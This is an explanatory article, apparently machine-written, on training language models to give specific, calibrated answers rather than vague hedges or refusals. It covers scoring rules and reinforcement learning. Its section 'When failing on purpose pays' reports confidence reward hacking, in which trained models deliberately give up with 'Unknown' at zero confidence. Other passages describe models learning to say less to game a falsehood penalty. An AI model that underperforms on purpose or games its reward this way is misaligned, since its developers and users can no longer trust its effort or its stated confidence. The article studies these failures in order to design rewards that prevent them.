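# Training language models to give informative answers instead of hedges

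## Why avoiding false statements can mean saying little

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment (a *token*). People use chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, to look up facts, draft medical notes and check legal questions. Some of what the models write is false, and readers often can't tell because the false sentences are as fluent as the true ones. Researchers call these fluent errors *hallucinations*.

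Developers reduce hallucination partly through further training, in which they score a model's answers to questions and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If every false statement lowers the score and useful statements never raise it, the safest course is to say very little. Several research groups have therefore designed training objectives that penalize uninformative caution.

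### Four answers to one question

Suppose someone asks a model when the novelist Haruki Murakami was born. The correct year is 1949. Here are four possible answers:

- "He was born in 1949."
- "He was born in the twentieth century."
- "I don't know."
- "He was probably born in 1949. I'd put that at 80%."

When a model is asked for the year of an event, the year alone is the best answer if the model reliably gets such dates right. The century is true but nearly useless, and "I don't know" is an *abstention*, a refusal to answer. The year with a probability gives the reader a usable answer and shows how far to trust it, and it is the most honest of these answers for a model that gets such dates right four times in five. The answers also differ in *specificity*, meaning how many possibilities a claim rules out. "The twentieth century" leaves a hundred candidate years, "the 1940s" leaves ten,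 and "1949" leaves one.

If the reward is −1 for any answer that contains a false statement and 0 for any other, all four answers score 0. But before the model answers, it has only some chance $p$ of getting the year right, so the plain date has an expected reward of $-(1-p)$. At $p = 0.8$ that is −0.2, while the century has an expected reward of practically 0. So for any $p$ below 1, the reward ranks the vague answer above the good one on average.

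*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests language models on 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. It counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, and notes that a model which replies "No comment" to every question is therefore perfectly truthful. So it also scores whether an answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty the question raises. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but only repeats the question. The largest version answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

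In TruthfulQA, the best model tested gave true answers 58% of the time, but answers that were both true and informative only 21% of the time. The human participant scored 94% and 87%. Well over half of the model's true answers therefore carried no useful information, which the truth score alone doesn't show. The models tested are long out of date, and their scores don't describe current ones.

It may be hard to fix this with a better standard of honesty. *Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for how to develop and govern AI systems that do not lie, describes a broad standard under which a system should also avoid using true statements to mislead. But it concedes that this standard is too vague to specify precisely, and adopts the narrower primary standard of avoiding negligent falsehoods. That standard is sensible to enforce, but a system can fully meet it by saying nothing.

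### Omission, vagueness and uniform doubt

Uninformative caution comes in three forms, and a training objective that discourages one of them may leave the others alone.

*Omission* means leaving the claim out. Abstention is the extreme case, but a long answer can also omit some claims while including others. For example, a biography might contain the person's profession and nationality but no dates. Omission reduces *coverage*, the share of the information a question calls for that the answer contains.

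*Vagueness* means replacing a claim with a weaker one that is harder to get wrong, as when a century stands in for a year.

A *hedge* is wording that lowers the speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "possibly" or "it depends". *Uniform doubt* means hedging every claim to the same degree. For example, "Murakami may have been born in Kyoto, possibly in 1949, and might have written *Norwegian Wood*" contains three specific, true claims, but a reader with time to check only one can't tell which to pick.

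A hedge is useful when it applies to the claim most likely to be wrong, as in "Murakami wrote *Norwegian Wood* and was born in Kyoto. I think the year was 1949, but I'm less sure of that." The total amount of doubt an answer expresses matters much less than whether it expresses more doubt where it is more likely to be wrong.

The hedges that models produce without prompting distinguish wrong answers from right ones poorly. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 24.7% of wrong answers carried a hedge, against 11.1% of right ones, which left 75.3% of errors with no hedge at all. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2% of the time. The hedges had an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

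The study also included questions with a missing referent, where a model has to guess what the question is about. A warning would be easy to add, but only 27 of 471 attempted answers stated an assumption or noted the missing context. The answers in this study were closer to uniformly confident than uniformly doubtful. But a reward that simply increased the number of hedges would make them uniformly doubtful instead, which would be no more useful to the reader.

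### How training turns a score into behaviour

A few pieces of machinery recur in nearly every method for making caution informative. In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. For a language model the action is a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, so the policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is just the model itself, seen as a distribution over answers. The *reward* $r(x,y)$ is one number for the answer. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual objective as

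$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers the new model produces. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the new model gives more probability to answers the old one would rarely have given. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises this drift. Developers include the penalty because the reward only approximates what they want, and a model that moves too far to increase its reward tends to produce answers that score well but aren't what they want.

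The most common algorithm in the work on confidence and factuality is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question it works as follows:

1. The current model samples a group of $G$ answers.
2. A scoring procedure gives each answer a reward $r_i$.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into an *advantage*, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}) / \text{std}$, where the mean and standard deviation run over the group.
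4. An update raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any probability far in one step.

Each answer is compared with other answers to the same question, so a small example can show the effect of a reward that only penalizes falsehoods. Suppose the model samples eight answers about when Murakami was born: three give 1949, two give a wrong year, two give only the century, and one is a refusal. The wrong years get −1 and everything else gets 0, so the mean is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each wrong year an advantage of −1.73 and each of the other six answers +0.58. The update therefore reinforces the refusal as strongly as it reinforces each correct answer. In total, the five answers that named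 a year receive −1.73, while the three that did not receive +1.73.

If all eight answers had been true, all the advantages would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the group, whether the answers were precise or empty.

The KL penalty slows this down but doesn't change its direction. Lambert derives the best possible policy under the penalised objective, which is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With the falsehood-only reward, the probability of each wrong date is multiplied by $e^{-1/\beta}$ relative to everything else, and the odds between the correct date and the century stay the same. This ideal policy can adjust every answer separately, but on a new question no label marks which date is false. A real network is more likely to carry over a manner of answering from training, and this reward never penalises vagueness or refusal.

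The main alternative to sampling and scoring during training is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers that someone has prepared in advance. Each pair has a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ to the same prompt, and training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right),$$

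where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each fraction measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains ground on the rejected one. DPO needs no separate reward model and is much cheaper to run. Whatever rule picks the winner of each pair plays the part of the reward, though, so a rule that prefers fewer false claims carries the same bias towards saying less.

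### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A question with one short answer is easy to grade, but a page of text about Murakami contains dozens of statements, some true and some not. Researchers grade such text with a procedure that *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) calls decompose-then-verify. A language model splits each sentence into separate claims, a search component looks up evidence for each claim on Wikipedia or the web, and a second model labels each claim supported or not supported based on that evidence.

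For this to work, each claim split from the text must be something evidence could settle, follow from the original sentence, and make sense alone, with "he" replaced by a name. Two widely used systems of this type are SAFE and VeriScore. In SAFE, a model searches the web for each individual fact. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes VeriScore as extracting only the checkable claims from text that mixes checkable and uncheckable content.

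Splitting answers into claims seems to work well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors read 410 automatically extracted claims from 15 answers. One claim misstated the original answer, and three claims were missing. The sample is small, and the check covered only whether the claims match the text. Whether the verdicts on them are right depends on what the search finds.

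Such checkers were hard to use during training because they were slow and GRPO needs a score for every sampled answer. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore's steps in parallel, which cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds.

The result is usually summarized as *factual precision*, the share of an answer's claims that evidence supports. Used as a reward, it has the same flaw as the falsehood penalty. Chen and colleagues note that an answer with one correct fact has the same perfect precision as an answer with fifty correct facts and no errors, but is far easier to produce. Models trained on precision alone do learn to write less. Vague claims such as "born in the twentieth century" also count as supported.

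### Calibration and resolution

Uniform doubt differs from omission and vagueness because it affects how much confidence a model attaches to its claims, rather than which claims it makes. The theory of expressing confidence is well developed, and much of it comes from weather forecasting.

Let a model answer $N$ questions and state with answer $i$ a confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1. Write $z_i = 1$ if the answer is right and $z_i = 0$ if it is wrong. The model is *calibrated* if stated confidence agrees with the frequency of being right: of all the answers it gives at 70%, 70% are correct. The standard measure of departures from this is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts the answers into $B$ bins of similar confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

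$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\,\bigr|.$$

*Resolution* measures how well the stated confidences separate true answers from false ones. Formally, it is the variance of accuracy across confidence levels, so it is zero if answers given at 90% confidence are right only as often as those given at 30%.

Two other scores compare each confidence directly with what happened. The *Brier loss* is the average squared gap, and the *log loss* is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome:

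$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - z_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{Log} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \bigl[\,z_i \ln c_i + (1-z_i)\ln(1-c_i)\,\bigr].$$

With the sign reversed either can serve as a reward. Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating their true probability. For the Brier loss this takes one line. If the true chance of being right is $p$ and the model states $c$, the expected loss is

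$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

and since the model's stated confidence affects only the first term, the minimum is at $c = p$. Setting the derivative of the expected log loss to zero gives the same answer. The practical difference lies in how they treat confident errors. A wrong answer at 99% costs 0.98 under the Brier loss and 4.6 under the log loss, and the log loss has no upper limit as the confidence approaches 100%.

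The Brier loss also splits into parts, which *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) sets out:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{reliability}.$$

Uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes and does not depend on the stated confidences. Despite its name, reliability is an error term, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. ECE measures roughly this gap and nothing else, so a forecaster can have an excellent ECE even if its forecasts are uninformative.

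### A hundred questions

If a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 10% chance on each of another 50, it will get about half of the 100 right.

Suppose a model answers half its questions correctly and states "50%" confidence every time. All the answers fall in one bin, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.5, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0, the best possible score. The Brier loss is 0.25, because each stated confidence is off by 0.5 and the loss squares that error.

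Suppose instead that the model assigns 90% confidence on the questions where its chance of being correct is 0.9 and 10% on the rest. Confidence matches accuracy in both bins, so the ECE is again 0. The Brier loss is $0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.09$. Uncertainty is 0.25 and reliability is 0 for both ways of answering, so the 0.16 difference in Brier loss comes entirely from resolution.

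Suppose a user gains 1 by acting on a true answer, loses 2 by acting on a false one, and gets nothing by ignoring it. Acting on an answer that has probability $p$ of being true has an expected value of $p - 2(1-p)$, which is positive only when $p$ is above two thirds. A user who hears "50%" for all 100 answers never acts and gains nothing. If the model instead says "90%" for 50 of them, the user acts on those 50 and expects to gain $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$ from each, or 35 in total.

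The table adds a third way of answering, in which the model sorts the questions correctly but states 60% and 40%.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Resolution | AUROC | Brier loss | Log loss | User's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 90% on 50, 10% on 50 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 35 |
| 60% on 50, 40% on 50 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0 |

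The timid version ranks these questions perfectly, but its stated confidences are wrong. AUROC doesn't detect the problem because, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, it depends only on how the confidences rank. A user who takes "60%" at face value stays below the two-thirds threshold and never acts. A user who has learned that this model's 60% means 90% could still collect the 35, which is some reason to prefer the timid version to the blanket "50%". The Brier score and log loss also score the timid version better, while ECE scores it worse.

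If a developer trained a model to minimise expected calibration error (ECE), the model could score well by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. A proper scoring rule penalises this blanket hedge.

The other simple policies also do badly in the decision example. If the model states all 100 answers flatly and the user believes them, the user gains 50 and loses 100. If the model refuses every question, the user gets 0, the same as when it answers "50%" every time. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes this case with the example of a doctor reading a computer-written clinical note. A confident wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong treatment, and an abstention leaves the doctor without any plausible diagnosis or likelihoods. If the note gives Condition A a 60% chance, the doctor can weigh that against the risks of treatment.

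Those risks differ from case to case, which is a good reason to have the model report a probability and leave the decision to the user. If the loss from a false answer changes to 0.5, the user's threshold drops to one third. That user acts on "50%" and expects a total of 25, compared with 42.5 from the model that separates its answers. If the loss changes to 10, the user acts on neither model's answers. The blanket hedge is never more useful than the separated answers, whatever the stakes.

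### The same gap in real models

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found a milder version of the 100-question example in real data. Using small open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, they compared stated confidence with a behavioural signal, the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. On 842 questions with both measures, stated confidence had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070) but half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier loss (0.171 against 0.147). The models were right on 28% of these questions, and stated confidence, once mapped to calibrated probabilities, mostly stayed near that figure. It never went above 50% in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set.

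The raw confidence scores were unhelpful because most were very high. When Ghosh and colleagues asked small models for a confidence from 0 to 100, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. A stronger model may well do better, but the result is a reason to be cautious about any paper that reports only expected calibration error (ECE).

A proper score is not enough by itself, either. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a reward that gives a point for a correct answer and subtracts a Brier penalty. A point for correctness alone encourages guessing. During training, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. They trace this to the confidence that models state before this training. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below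 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong.

Reinforcement learning can only reward responses the model produces. Wang and colleagues prove that the update to any confidence value is at most proportional to the probability that the model states it, and that if one value accounts for all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the responses, the total size of the update is at most $2\varepsilon$. In practice, the model shifted probability among a few high confidence values until its average confidence was about right. From an easier to a harder set of test problems, its accuracy dropped by 39.1%, but its mean confidence dropped by only 9.7%. The expected Brier reward is still highest when the stated confidence equals the probability of being correct, but a model that almost never says "20%" has a hard time learning to say it when it should.

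Scoring confidence properly discourages uniform doubt, but it doesn't discourage vagueness or omission, and if anything it favours them. More exploration doesn't fix this. In the 100-question example, the questions and answers were fixed and the model chose only a number, but a model that writes freely also chooses what to claim. When its stated confidence $p$ matches the probability that a claim is true, the claim's expected Brier loss is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.16 for "born in 1949" at 80% and about 0.01 for "born in the twentieth century" at 99%. A claim the model leaves out adds no loss. To discourage vagueness and omission, a reward has to give credit for what an answer rules out or for how much of the question it covers.

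## Rewarding correct answers and accurate confidence together

Some questions have one short answer that a program can check, such as a birth year or the result of a calculation. Giving a point for the right answer and nothing for a refusal removes the model's incentive to say little, but it also encourages guessing. Several groups have tried to fix the guessing problem by scoring the model's stated confidence together with its answer.

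### Why right-or-wrong grading pays for guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that ordinary grading helps hallucination persist. Most tests give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Under this grading, abstaining is never the best response, however unsure the model is, because some guess always has a chance of being right. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and the credit was minimal.

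On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, so a developer choosing between them on accuracy would choose o4-mini. But o4-mini guessed more. It answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

The remedy is to charge for errors. Pick a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, and give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for an error. A model with chance $p$ of being right then expects

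$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

from answering, which is positive only when $p$ is above $t$. An error costs 1 at $t = 0.5$, 3 at $t = 0.75$ and 9 at $t = 0.9$. The user in the 100-question example, who gained 1 from a true answer and lost 2 from a false one, has exactly this payoff with $t$ at two thirds.

Exams for people have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues also state the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't. They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, four leading models of late 2025. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this method cut Gemini's errors but lowered its score from 0.71 to 0.61. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the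 method raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55, and with stated penalties it helped all four models.

The models weren't cautious enough when they were only told the penalty, though. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the double-checking, so they would have done better by refusing every question. This is a reason to train models with the penalty as well as telling them about it.

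### One reward for every threshold

A developer who trains with this penalty still has to choose $t$, and errors harm some users more than others. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried to cover all these differences by varying $t$. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems, drawing a new $t$ at random for each problem and stating the scoring rule in the prompt.

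The model didn't learn to use the threshold. Its refusal rate hardly changed with the stated $t$, and it refused too often even at $t = 0$, where a wrong answer carries no penalty. These refusals often left its accuracy below that of a model trained on correctness alone. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to a noisy training signal.

Their second approach removes the threshold from the prompt. The model gives an answer and a confidence $c$, and the scoring procedure treats it as having answered for every user with a threshold below $c$ and abstained for everyone else. The reward sums the results over all thresholds.

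To derive it, multiply the three scores by $1-t$. This leaves the point at which answering pays where it was, and keeps the penalty from growing without limit as $t$ approaches 1. A correct answer now earns $1-t$, a wrong one earns $-t$ and abstaining earns 0. Then integrate over the thresholds at which the model answers, from 0 up to $c$:

$$\text{correct: } \int_0^c (1-t)\,dt = c - \frac{c^2}{2}, \qquad \text{wrong: } -\int_0^c t\,dt = -\frac{c^2}{2}.$$

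Doubling these gives $2c - c^2$, which equals $1-(1-c)^2$, for a correct answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. With $z = 1$ for a correct answer and $z = 0$ for a wrong one, a single formula covers both cases:

$$r = z - (c - z)^2.$$

The reward is a point for being right, minus the Brier loss. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

$$2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

Whatever answer the model gives, its best confidence is $c = p$, and reporting that confidence gives an expected reward of $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model maximizes its reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. One trained model can therefore serve users with any confidence threshold.

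In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) arrived at the same reward differently, by adding a Brier term to the usual correctness reward. They proved that the sum favours both correct answers and accurate confidence. Their paper came out in July 2025, two months before *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that Wu and colleagues built on.

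The combined reward doesn't stop a model from guessing. If a guess has a 5% chance of being correct and the model reports 5% confidence, it earns 0.0025 on average. This is more than zero, so the break-even probability is 0 and the model should attempt every question. The benefit is that the model reports its low confidence along with the guess. If an application shows the answer without the confidence, its users get the same false statements as before. The grader also has to reject vague answers, which would otherwise earn more because they are more likely to be correct.

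### Results on questions and mathematics

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO without the KL penalty. For each question, the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, where answering requires combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both of the relevant ones for a third of the questions, one for another third, and neither for the rest. The model therefore had good reason to be more confident in some answers than in others. The researchers trained a second model on 15,000 mathematics problems.

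Wu and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO, and tested on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition-style problems. The table compares the combined reward with a reward for correctness alone. The first three tests come from Damani and colleagues. The last comes from Wu and colleagues, who use a smoothed form of ECE that doesn't depend on the choice of bins.

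| Test | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Combined | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Six other question sets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Six other question sets | Combined | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
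| Mathematics | Combined | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| BeyondAIME | Correctness only | 36.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| BeyondAIME | Combined | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.16 |

The first row describes a model that is right 63% of the time but states nearly 100% confidence every time, which produces an ECE of 0.37. The combined reward removes almost all of that error and lowers accuracy by less than one point. The accuracy gain on BeyondAIME is three or four problems out of 100, so it may be due to chance.

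Resolution on HotpotQA improved less than the ECE suggests. Assigning 62% confidence to every answer would give a Brier loss of 0.235, only slightly worse than the trained model's 0.21. On BeyondAIME, the same approach would give 0.239, while the trained model reached 0.161, so its confidences separated right answers from wrong ones much better there.

The starting model seems to matter. When Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment with Qwen3-8B, ECE fell only from 0.36 to 0.23 and AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.58. This fits what Wang and colleagues saw with the same reward and model, which had little to learn from because it almost never stated a low confidence. By contrast, Wu and colleagues started with a model that already had an AUROC of 0.72 on BeyondAIME.

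Most of the benefit comes from the reward, not from asking the model to reflect. When Damani and colleagues had the model trained only for correctness write an analysis of its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the model trained with the combined reward to skip the analysis, its ECE was still 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long.

They also tried rewarding abstention directly, with 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for an error. This creates the same incentives as the penalty of Kalai and colleagues at $t = 0.5$. When told to answer every question and state its confidence, the resulting model had an ECE of 0.31. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the model wasn't trained to state its confidence. But it illustrates that training with this single threshold can teach a model only whether its chance of being correct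 is above or below one half.

A separate classifier comes closer to matching the combined reward. Damani and colleagues trained a second 7B model to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. It did nearly as well on HotpotQA (ECE 0.07, AUROC 0.66), but its AUROC on the six other question sets was 0.58, against 0.68 for the combined reward. Using it also requires running two large models.

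The skill carries over only partly to unfamiliar questions. An ECE of 0.21 on the six other question sets is a big improvement on 0.46 but still a large error. Wu and colleagues ran a harder test, giving SimpleQA to a model they had trained only on mathematics. It answered about 6% correctly both before and after training, but its smoothed ECE fell from 0.82 to 0.46 and its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. They point out that their small model matches Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration error on this test.

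That comparison makes the result look better than it is, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also did badly. An error of 0.46 in a model that is right 6% of the time implies an average stated confidence of roughly 50%. Stating 6% confidence in every answer would give a Brier loss of 0.055, while the trained model's was 0.341. The model had learned something about which of its answers were better, but its confidence was still far too high on the new subject.

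Wu and colleagues also tested a confidence estimate that the model doesn't have to write out. PPO trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the reward. When the reward is correctness, the critic's output at the end of an answer estimates the chance that the answer is right. This was the best-calibrated signal on BeyondAIME, with a smoothed ECE of 0.06, but on SimpleQA its smoothed ECE was 0.67, worse than that of the stated confidence.

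In one variant of the training, Damani and colleagues prepared the mathematics model with 500 worked examples whose uncertainty analyses came from a stronger model. Calibration improved, but accuracy outside mathematics fell to 43.8%, from 50.9% without the preparation. They read the outputs and found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning, then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt telling it not to do this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

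Stated confidence is also useful when a model answers the same question many times. Damani and colleagues found that weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence gave better accuracy than a plain majority vote. But Wu and colleagues note that confidence doesn't help choose between two different answers, one of them right, if the model assigns 50% to both, even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

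### When failing on purpose pays

The proof that the combined reward favours accuracy depends on the weight given to the Brier loss. Suppose a developer doubles that weight to emphasise calibration. If the model has a 0.3 chance of being right and states that confidence, an attempt earns $0.3 - 2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = -0.12$ on average. Writing "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 earns 0, because the grader marks the answer wrong but the Brier loss is also 0, so the model does better by giving up. With the original weight, the attempt earns $0.3^2 = 0.09$ on average, which is more than giving up earns.

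Under some reward functions, a model earns more reward by answering wrongly or not at all, with low stated confidence, than by trying to answer correctly. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this *confidence reward hacking* and works out which reward functions prevent it.

Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a correct answer with stated confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. A model with chance $p$ that reports it honestly expects

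$$V(p) = p\,f(p) + (1-p)\,g(p).$$

A model can lower its chance of being correct from $p$ to any smaller $q$ by giving its best answer with probability $q/p$ and nonsense otherwise. If $V(q)$ is larger than $V(p)$, doing this raises its expected reward. To avoid that incentive, $V$ must never fall as $p$ rises.

Tan and colleagues prove that honesty and full effort are both optimal exactly when two conditions hold. The first is that some function $w(c) \ge 0$ satisfies

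$$f'(c) = w(c), \qquad g'(c) = -\,w(c)\,\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The second is that at the lowest confidence a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The first condition ensures that an honest confidence report maximizes the expected reward. If the true chance is $p$, the expected reward changes with $c$ at the rate $w(c)(p-c)/(1-c)$, so it never decreases as $c$ rises to $p$ and never increases after that. If $w$ is positive everywhere, $c = p$ is the only report that maximizes it.

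Effort follows from both conditions together. Differentiating $V$ gives $V'(p) = f(p) - g(p)$, because the terms with $f'$ and $g'$ cancel. As confidence rises, $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises. So if a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence level, it does so at every level, and $V$ never decreases.

The function $w(c)$ is the weight that the reward gives to users whose threshold is $c$, for whom the penalty for an error is $c/(1-c)$. So, apart from constant bonuses, every reward that is safe in this sense is a weighted average of the threshold scores that Kalai and colleagues proposed. The combined reward uses the weight $w(c) = 2(1-c)$.

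The second condition limits the weight $k$ on a Brier penalty to at most 1, which is the ordinary unweighted penalty. At confidence near 0, a correct answer scores about $1-k$ and a wrong one about 0, so a larger $k$ would score the correct answer lower. With $k = 2$, giving up scores better than trying whenever the chance of being right is below one half.

A log score doesn't work at any weight, because the score for a correct answer falls toward minus infinity as the stated confidence approaches 0. Developers can fix this by setting a minimum confidence the model may state and giving the log score a small weight. Tan and colleagues used a minimum of 1/202 and a weight of about 0.19, without a notable loss of accuracy.

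Their main experiments trained Qwen 2.5 3B on four datasets. They modified HotpotQA by randomly removing two of the supplied sources, and counted questions as harder if they lost more relevant sources. The table gives accuracy after training.

| Reward | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, hard | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
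| Correctness and Brier penalty | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Correctness and doubled Brier penalty | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Correctness and log score | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On modified HotpotQA, the doubled penalty reduced the number of correct answers by 16% on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. On DeepMath, it reduced accuracy to about zero at every difficulty level. Some responses were just "Unknown", with confidence 0. Scoring confidence alone, with either the Brier or the log score, had the same effect on all four datasets.

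BigMath is the exception. The doubled penalty did almost no harm there, even though the model answered only about a third of the hard problems correctly and so had plenty to gain from giving up on them. Damani and colleagues got a similarly surprising result with the log score. In a toy task, their model could either predict which of five options would be drawn next or enter an invalid option with confidence 0. Under the log score, it entered the invalid option nearly every time. On HotpotQA, the same reward gave 59.5% accuracy and no sign of giving up. Under an unsafe reward, a model can earn a higher reward by hacking, but whether it learns to do so seems to depend on the model and the data. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when it happens.

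Calibration scores can't reveal the problem. In the toy task, the model that always gave up scored a perfect 0 on both ECE and Brier loss. Average accuracy can also hide the problem, because a model may improve on easy questions while it gives up on hard ones, so a developer would have to track accuracy by difficulty.

Another option is to score only the model's confidence in an answer it has already given, as *Rewarding Doubt* (Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues, 2025) does with a clipped log score. If training adjusts only the stated confidence and not the answer, the model can't raise its score by answering badly, so any proper scoring rule is safe from this problem. But training then no longer improves the answers.

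Damani and colleagues trained two versions of this idea with the Brier score, both starting from their correctness-only model. Applying the training signal to the whole response reduced accuracy to zero. When the signal was limited to the analysis and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was a respectable 0.08, but AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for the combined reward. This second model had learned roughly how often it was right but very little about which answers were right. Damani and colleagues suspect that a model already trained on correctness is a poor starting point for learning confidence, so the gap may be due more to the order of training than to scoring confidence separately.

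### Leaning towards overconfidence or underconfidence

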